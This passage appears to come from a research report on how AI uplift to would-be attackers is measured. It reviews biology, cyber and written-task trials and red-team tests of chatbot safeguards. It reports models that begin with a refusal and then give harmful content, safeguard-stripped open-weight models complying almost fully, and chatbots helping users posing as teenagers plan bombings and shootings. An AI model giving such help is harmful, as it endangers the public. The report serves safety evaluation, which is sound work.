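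*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 members of the public and found that the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, military experience and a diagnosed mental disorder, among other things. This helps to show which traits are unusual, but the most useful comparison for studying the knowledge barrier would be with people who wanted to attack, tried to work out how, and gave up. A general survey of that size would include few such people, if any, and they would be unlikely to say so.

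More recent studies have extended the record but still have these limits. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* compares lone actors, pairs and groups among 143 convicted attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Attackers on the extreme right were more likely to act alone or in pairs, and Islamist extremists were more likely to act in groups. The data come from specialist risk assessments, which are more detailed than press reports, but the sample excludes attackers who died and plotters who were never caught.

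Firearms were the most common weapon in CLAT, but blades predominate in Europol's newer figures for 2025, which suggests that the choice of weapon has changed. Twelve attacks in one year are too few to establish a trend, and Europol's count of completed attacks is not directly comparable with CLAT's count of plots. Still, guns caused almost nine-tenths of the deaths in CLAT, so its average death toll may be a poor guide to lone attacks in Europe now.

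## How uplift is measured

Measuring uplift requires comparing what the same attacker would achieve with and without better information. Records of past attacks can't provide this comparison, because nobody can rerun an attack with only the information changed. Researchers use five kinds of evidence: knowledge benchmarks, response tests, written-task trials, hands-on trials and counts of real cases. The first two examine a model by itself, the trials add people, and only the case counts concern actual attackers.

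### Testing the model alone

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Benchmarks are the easiest way to follow progress because developers can rerun them on every new model.

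Low benchmark scores used to be reassuring, since a model that knew less than an expert seemed unlikely to turn a novice into one. In biology, models now beat experts on most benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that benchmarks alone no longer suffice for judging risk. High scores don't establish danger either, because benchmarks don't test how well a user can work with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

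Response tests measure whether a model will answer a harmful request, which depends on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance in its own safeguard tests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Graders can check an answer's accuracy but not what a novice could do with it, so these tests are better for comparing safeguards than for measuring uplift.

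### Adding people

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the cause.

In a written-task trial, participants write a plan or a set of instructions and specialists grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some participants planned with only a search engine, and others had a language model from the start. The researchers call the difference between the two groups' scores generative uplift. Part of the search-engine group returned on a second day to improve their plans with the model, and the change in their scores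 is revisionist uplift. This second measure is weaker because nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra day.

The graders did not know which plans were written with AI help. They scored accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance that each stage would succeed. Those estimates are opinions, since no one carried out the plans. If graders are too generous to everyone, the error largely cancels when the groups are compared, but a bias towards polished writing would not cancel, because models write fluently. Good text also need not mean much uplift. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction, yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed what they call material uplift in only one of the four fields.

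Hands-on trials test whether people can do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls an improvement in this ability "real uplift", to distinguish it from better knowledge. Its pilot had only ten participants, so it could only try out the method. Hong and colleagues ran a larger trial for the non-profit Active Site, with 153 novices and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Outside biology, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges.

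Controlled trials provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it may affect how hard they try. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial did not measure how hard either is to get. Trials are also slow and expensive. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

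Counts of real cases are the only evidence about people who mean harm, and one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that attackers never use AI. But a count has no denominator and no control group. If police find chatbot conversations in ten cases, nobody knows how many other people asked similar questions and gave up. The count may also rise simply because chatbots have become common. If half the adults in a country use them, perhaps half of its attackers will have used them too, even if the chatbots made no difference to any attack.

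### The risk ratio and the risk difference

Trials often compare the share of people who succeed with AI to the share who succeed without it. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second, and the risk difference is the first minus the second. "Risk" comes from medical research and here means the chance of success. A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0, means that people succeeded equally often with and without AI.

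Two results with the same risk ratio can have very different risk differences. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the risk difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second. The estimated number of extra successful attacks is the risk difference multiplied by the number of people who try.

Suppose 6 of 100 people succeed at a task without AI and 9 of another 100 succeed with it. The risk difference is 3 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5, meaning the success rate is 50% higher with AI. Chance could easily produce this difference, because it is only three extra successes. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

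The usual calculation starts from the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, which is about 0.41. The standard error, which measures how far chance tends to move that figure, is √(1/9 − 1/100 + 1/6 − 1/100), or about 0.51. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the logarithm is −0.59 to 1.40, which converts back to risk ratios from about 0.55 to 4.1.

So the results are compatible with AI nearly halving people's chance of success, making no difference, or quadrupling it, which would be dangerous. Reporting that AI made "no significant difference" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that AI made no difference, which is a much stronger claim.

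With 1,000 people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 to 2.1. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6% to 9%. Few trials are close to that size. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, which covered 16 studies. The median study had 110 participants in total, and only three had more than 1,000.

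Intervals in real trials can be just as wide. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups.

This makes it hard to choose how difficult the task should be. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easy one leaves no room for improvement. In their own pilot, three of the five people without AI completed the task, although staff had helped those who got stuck. But if the task is so hard that people with AI also fail, researchers learn little from the trial. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the risk ratio can't be calculated, because its denominator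 is zero. To avoid these problems, researchers can record how far each person gets, or let people attempt a later stage after failing an earlier one.

Researchers also disagree about whether uplift studies should aim for a verdict. The Los Alamos team thinks people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests, and would rather collect detailed observations of where AI helps or misleads. Gupta and colleagues want to fix the threshold for material uplift in advance. Observation is probably the better way to learn how uplift happens. But developers have tied release decisions to thresholds, and a threshold chosen after the results are in can too easily be adjusted to fit them.

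### From one step to the whole

A trial usually tests only part of a project, and an improvement in that part may improve the chance of completing the whole project by much less. For example, a hypothetical project has three independent steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10. If AI raises the chance of completing the first step by 30 percentage points, to 0.8, the chance of completing all three rises by only 6 points, to 0.16.

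The risk ratio is 1.6 for both the first step and the whole, so readers can't see this shrinkage in a report that gives only the ratio. Even if AI made the first step certain to succeed, the total probability of success would rise only to 0.20.

The result also depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. If the extra people whom AI gets through the first step are only half as likely as the others to complete the rest, the total is 0.13 instead of 0.16. But AI may help with more than one step. Raising all three chances by a fifth gives about 0.17, slightly more than the large improvement to the first step alone. A trial of a single step would miss most of that effect.

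Forecasters seem to reason in a similar way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, about the Active Site trial. Respondents were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. These estimates are judgements, and most of the group had expected AI to help more in the real trial than it did. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices or chatbots, so part of the estimated risk would not have changed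 whatever the trial found.

### Choices that move the result

The comparison group is the most important choice. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a traditional search engine. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries that search engines now place above their results, but four of the 76 people in that group still admitted occasionally using AI. Such lapses make the groups more alike, which tends to hide an effect. An internet without AI is also becoming an artificial condition, since ordinary searches now often involve AI.

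A developer about to release a model may prefer to compare it with the models people already have. This comparison is reasonable, but repeating it with each release can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of five successive models raised the success rate by a fifth over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the final rate would be about two and a half times the original. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

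Measured uplift depends on how much participants know about the subject and how well they use AI. People who know nothing about the subject may be unable to use good advice, while experts may not need it. For the chemistry part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course but excluded anyone with a finished degree. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with AI never sent it a picture, although all participants had received four hours of training in using such tools. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, that training only the AI group could teach it something about the task and so inflate the result. Training both groups avoids this.

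Would-be attackers may also differ from volunteers in persistence, judgement and mental state, and it isn't obvious which group would learn better. Trials of about a hundred people mainly measure the average effect. But a few attackers cause most of the deaths, so the effect on an unusually able or persistent person could matter more than the average, and a trial might not include anyone like that.

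A trial's length can affect the measured uplift. If AI only makes people faster, a short trial may show a large difference in completion that would disappear if everyone had another month. A short trial can also understate uplift, because people need time to learn what to ask. Some written-task trials last between a few hours and two days, whereas lone actors often prepare for months.

A trial run with safeguards on measures roughly what the public product offers, while one run with them off is closer to measuring what someone could get if the safeguards failed. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Neither choice is wrong, but a developer that tests only with safeguards on may make a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which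 safeguards were active.

Results also go out of date quickly. METR counted four launches of leading models during the Active Site trial in the summer of 2025. Participants received some of the new models partway through, so its results reflect a changing mix of models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models available during the trial had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed the same model refusing more requests than before.

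METR proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each new model still predict what people can do with it. If a trial showed that a model already in use helped people more than the benchmarks predicted, its developer could tighten the safeguards. That would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall it.

### Why researchers use proxy tasks

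No published trial appears to have measured uplift in explosives work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper on Meta's open-weight models, describes a study of "CBRNE" planning, where the E stands for explosives, but the teams wrote plans only for biological or chemical attacks. The Amazon study left out explosives. Unpublished work may exist, since three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

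The law is one obstacle to running an uplift trial. Many countries forbid people to make explosives without a licence, and licensing is meant to restrict the work to competent people in suitable places. A trial needs novices who work it out for themselves, so its organisers would have to persuade a regulator to permit almost exactly what the rules are meant to prevent.

The ethical obstacle is harder to remove. The Los Alamos researchers' first requirement for a task was safety. It must not involve hazardous materials, and no likely mistake may create them. Beginners make mistakes, and a trial is informative partly because it records those mistakes. With explosives, a mistake could kill the participant or someone nearby who never agreed to take part. If participants succeeded, the experiment would have taught strangers a dangerous skill.

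Studies that only ask for written plans avoid the physical danger, but researchers must then keep the collected attack plans secret, which makes the results hard for others to check. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which could publish a statement about them.

Researchers therefore use safer substitute tasks, called proxies, such as following long instructions or working out why something went wrong. The Los Alamos team wants a proxy to resemble what the imagined attacker would face, including the equipment, and to have an outcome that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. However, researchers can't run the real task to check how closely the proxy resembles it.

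Biology is an even weaker proxy for explosives, partly because the two may need different amounts of practical skill. Hong and colleagues also allowed unlimited attempts, whereas a lone actor who fails may be injured or arrested. A biology trial could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect on explosives work, and researchers could not tell which from its results. Even within one field, researchers can study only a few routes, and one of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

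## What controlled trials have found

In biology trials, novices with AI did several times better on written tasks than novices with only the internet. But in the one large trial of laboratory work, those with AI were no more likely to complete the whole job. Most of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and a later reanalysis suggests that those models' mistakes partly explain the laboratory result.

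### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran a trial for Active Site with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main kinds of laboratory work involved. From late June to late August 2025, 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 used only the internet.

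Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home. Three of the five tasks formed the core workflow, a safer stand-in for the laboratory work of producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The results for individual tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists, mostly lean the other way:

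| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (80% with AI against 63% without) and statistically significant. But because there were several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result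 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

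For the whole core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, this gives a success rate of about 9% with AI, with an interval of about 5% to 15%. The trial is strong evidence against a tenfold improvement for the average novice, but it can't rule out a modest improvement or even a doubling. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing the core workflow.

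People with AI also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary divides the work differently and puts the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 steps.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

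The median forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey were that 12% of participants would complete the core workflow without AI and 27% would with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. The trial's results clearly contradict the 27% forecast. They don't rule out the ratio between the two medians, 2.25, which falls inside the interval for the core workflow. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

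### Written tasks

The effect looks much larger when novices only have to produce answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Ten participants from non-science backgrounds answered six sets of questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, generally one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

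Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The headline finding that they were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The effect is large, although most of the question sets depended on the same ten people.

People with AI did better than people without it on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, so the AI had less to find. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so these scores do not show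 that the novices knew more than virologists.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers, but a novice who overrules a model in an unfamiliar subject will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that people were badly overconfident with or without AI. Those who had AI and said they were completely certain averaged about 45%.

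The UK AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for a virology task. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute doesn't give the underlying success rates, so the size of the increase in success is unclear. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, or a rate of 50% to about 82%.

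Anthropic's early trials had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to work on their plans. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Consultants at Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. With groups this small, a trial can detect a large effect but can estimate its size only roughly.

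### Smaller laboratory trials and a cyber trial

The pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task in bacterial genetics. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had finished. The paper gives a total of three of five for the group without AI, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two.

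The observations of the pilot's staff are more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use images and sound often gave participants instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem didn't seem to occur with the text-based model used in the final version, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A novice will soon notice that a button doesn't exist, but may not notice other mistakes until much later.

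Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which the company saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, which left little room for AI to improve the results. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figure for people without AI. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, since more persistent people may have asked more questions and worked harder. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

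The RAND trial for the same institute tested cyberattacks, which need no laboratory skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying ability attempted three simulated attacks, each a long sequence of steps. Half of the participants had AI. Few of the differences in completion between the groups were statistically significant, and almost everyone in both groups failed the two harder attacks.

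On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices but by only 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gains came in the first few steps. RAND suggests that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people did.

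### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between the written and laboratory results arises because the written result is an odds ratio (4.16) and the laboratory result is a risk ratio (1.42), which are on different scales. If 5% of answers were right without AI, the odds ratio in the study by Zhang and colleagues corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval to about 2.4. The interval for a typical laboratory task extends up to 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly and the effects could be the same size, though they probably aren't.

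Newer models or weaker safeguards do not explain the difference between the two studies. Both ran largely in 2025 and gave people several of the same models. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. In the written study, nearly 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards, and any obstruction would have reduced the measured uplift and narrowed the gap.

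A better explanation is that the model can do much more of a written task than of a laboratory one. A novice can get credit for handing in the model's answer with few changes, without understanding it. In a laboratory, somebody still has to apply the answer to real materials, notice what happens and decide what to do next. That takes the practical knowledge that Kenney thought militants could gain only by doing.

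Participants' views support this. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. The groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the change probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

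A mistake also does more damage in a long laboratory task than on a quiz, because it can spoil every later step, however well the person performs it. If a task had ten steps and a person had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, they would average 90% on a quiz about the steps but complete the whole task only about 35% of the time.

RAND's results suggest that a task's length and difficulty matter even when it requires no manual skill. Participants worked entirely on computers, like those in the written biology study, yet AI produced no clear increase in completed attacks. But safeguards may have limited how much AI helped them. Half the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

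### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the Active Site result using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They challenge many commentators' reading of the result as evidence that a lack of practical skill was stopping novices. The reanalysis concentrated on assembling DNA, the task on which the AI group had done slightly worse. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so good AI advice should have been especially useful.

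Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. Only 29 of the 60 could have succeeded, because 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The researchers found this by checking which materials each person used in that attempt. The original analysis had counted only requests, and 56 people had requested the right materials, which made it look as though most of those who failed did so in the hands-on work. But many people had ordered other items as well.

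This raises the success rate at the manual stage from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did, but most of the group would still have failed. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

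Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, but this may not explain every wrong choice. Some people may have asked a vague question, or misunderstood or ignored a good answer. The recount here covers only the AI group, so it cannot show whether those people chose worse than people who relied on the internet. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but their comparison used the measure that proved unreliable in the reanalysis.

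If the main obstacle was manual skill, better models would help only as far as they could teach it, but if it was bad advice, some of the obstacle may already have gone. The 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. However, their evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet observed novices acting on the newer models' advice.

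### How long practical skills take to learn

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling a basic instrument to diagnosing an undocumented failure, and that treating these as a single barrier makes it look more formidable than it is. They don't deny that people need practice.

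Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days to learn under supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose new kinds of failure can take years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational skills. Security policy should therefore not depend on attackers being inexperienced.

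Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students enter an international biology competition each year. The success of these students shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but it is poor evidence about people learning alone, because most of them had teachers, equipped laboratories and colleagues to ask. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs who work at home. Their situation is closer to learning alone, but the amateurs who become known are mostly those who succeeded.

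The Active Site trial provides better evidence, but its results are mixed. More than half the people without AI managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, so this supports the claim that novices can acquire some practical skills quickly. But fewer than one in five people without AI assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and only 6.6% completed the whole core workflow. The eight-week trial may have been too short. A trial of several months could show whether more people would succeed with practice or whether the remaining difficulties need expert judgement.

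If Jia and colleagues are right, a finding of low uplift is also less reassuring, because it may only mean that people can manage without AI, as they did in Anthropic's laboratory study. Policymakers would miss this if they looked only at the difference between the groups.

### Trials with newer models

No hands-on trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from developers' tests of written work. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with AI. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 users and 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

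The drop to 4.3 fits the claim that newer models give better advice. But Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, so either progress was uneven or the differences partly reflect who took part. The figures also compare the models with one another, not with the internet alone. In a separate trial of planning for a catastrophic biological attack, graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

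After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core workflow in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their earlier forecasts had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected. They also lacked the evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues that many of the failures began with the choice of materials. A project announced in the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* will examine how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability.

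### What may carry over to explosives

Any conclusion about bomb-making from these trials is an inference. In its review of the Active Site trial, METR suggests that the result is informative about many other threats, especially since models' scores on many benchmarks appear to be correlated across subjects. This correlation is a reason to expect a model that is good at biology to know a lot about other sciences, but a much weaker reason to expect people to gain the same practical benefit from that knowledge, because subjects differ in how much they depend on skill.

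The warning against relying on written tests probably applies to explosives too, because errors accumulate in any long task and a person still has to carry out the advice. It's unclear whether the gap between written and practical results would be the same size. Nobody knows what share of novices would succeed at explosives work even without AI, and the record of known plots isn't enough to work it out.

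A figure such as 1.4 also should not be applied to explosives. It comes from volunteers, most of them students, who used mid-2025 models in an equipped laboratory, and the reanalysis suggests it may already be out of date even for biology.

Both the laboratory trial and the cyber trial found signs that AI helps people get started. If that were true of lone actors, more of them might begin projects they could not finish. More attempts would create more chances of success and of accidents, but also more opportunities for other people to notice.

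The trials could not measure whether AI leads people to attempt something harder, because the researchers chose the tasks. A lone actor chooses his own method, and most of those who completed attacks in the EU in 2025 used a blade. If a chatbot persuaded such a person that he could build a bomb, he might try to, even if the chatbot had made him no more likely to succeed. He might then fail with a bomb when he would have succeeded with a knife, or he might kill more people than he otherwise could have.

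## What chatbots answer when tested

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices did explosives work with AI, but several organisations have asked chatbots for help with attacks, including bombings, and graded the answers. Safeguards often failed in these tests, which date from 2025 and 2026. In the one test with separate refusal rates, models refused questions about explosives more often than harmful questions in general. The tests are much weaker evidence about what an attacker could have done with the answers than about whether safeguards work.

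### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. According to Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in CTC Sentinel, the team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them on 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test was a single written question and answer, with no follow-up. All the questions were in English, according to Tech Against Terrorism's press release *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026).

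The graders judged that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search. The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have counted 72% as refusals.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of requests about some other kinds of weapon. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask. If the team spread its questions evenly and explosives were one of the 26 categories, the 80% figure is based on about 95 answers, and chance could move it by eight percentage points in either direction.

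Serious failures can occur even when the refusal rate is high. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the graders could find in public sources. Nine gave answers the graders judged accurate and detailed enough to act on, and some of those answers concerned explosives.

The choice of models affects the overall result. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, including two altered versions whose safeguards other people had removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all their compliant answers counted as usable help, excluding these two would lower the average from a third to about 28%. The average also gives a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure a typical user's chance of getting help.

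Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, because a real user who meets a refusal can keep trying. If a model refuses 80% of requests and each request is independent, the chance that it refuses five in a row is only about 33%. Real refusals are not independent, since a model that has refused once will probably refuse something similar, but persistence must help somewhat. But the figures are not a lower bound on harm, because an attacker also has to be able to use the answer.

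By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Kitson (2026) also gives the share as 60%, slightly lower than the article's title, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, suggests. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

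This is a strict rule, and the result depends heavily on how many requests the testers make. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of giving a complete answer to each of 200 requests would fail about 63% of the time. The rule is defensible, since one complete answer may be all an attacker wants. But the October figure is a share of models and the July figure is a share of responses, so the change from a third to three-fifths does not mean that safeguards got worse.

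A test made up entirely of harmful requests also cannot measure how much safeguards hinder other users. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score even though it would be useless to a chemistry teacher.

### Ten chatbots and a teenage user

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, tested ten popular chatbots with the broadcaster CNN. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and gave the chatbots 18 scenarios in which users were planning school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The researchers ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

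Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, and the other two refused most of the time. The result is more troubling because a user whose account gives an age of 13 should face a company's strictest safeguards.

The eight-in-ten result is less informative about the knowledge barrier. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU site on children's safety online, lists the kinds of help the chatbots gave, including where to buy weapons near a given place and maps of schools and political offices. Someone planning a shooting could use this information, but they could also find much of it with a map and a search engine, and it has little to do with learning to build anything. The result also combines bombings with shootings, so it can't be compared with Tech Against Terrorism's 80% refusal rate for explosives.

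### The Government Accountability Office's test

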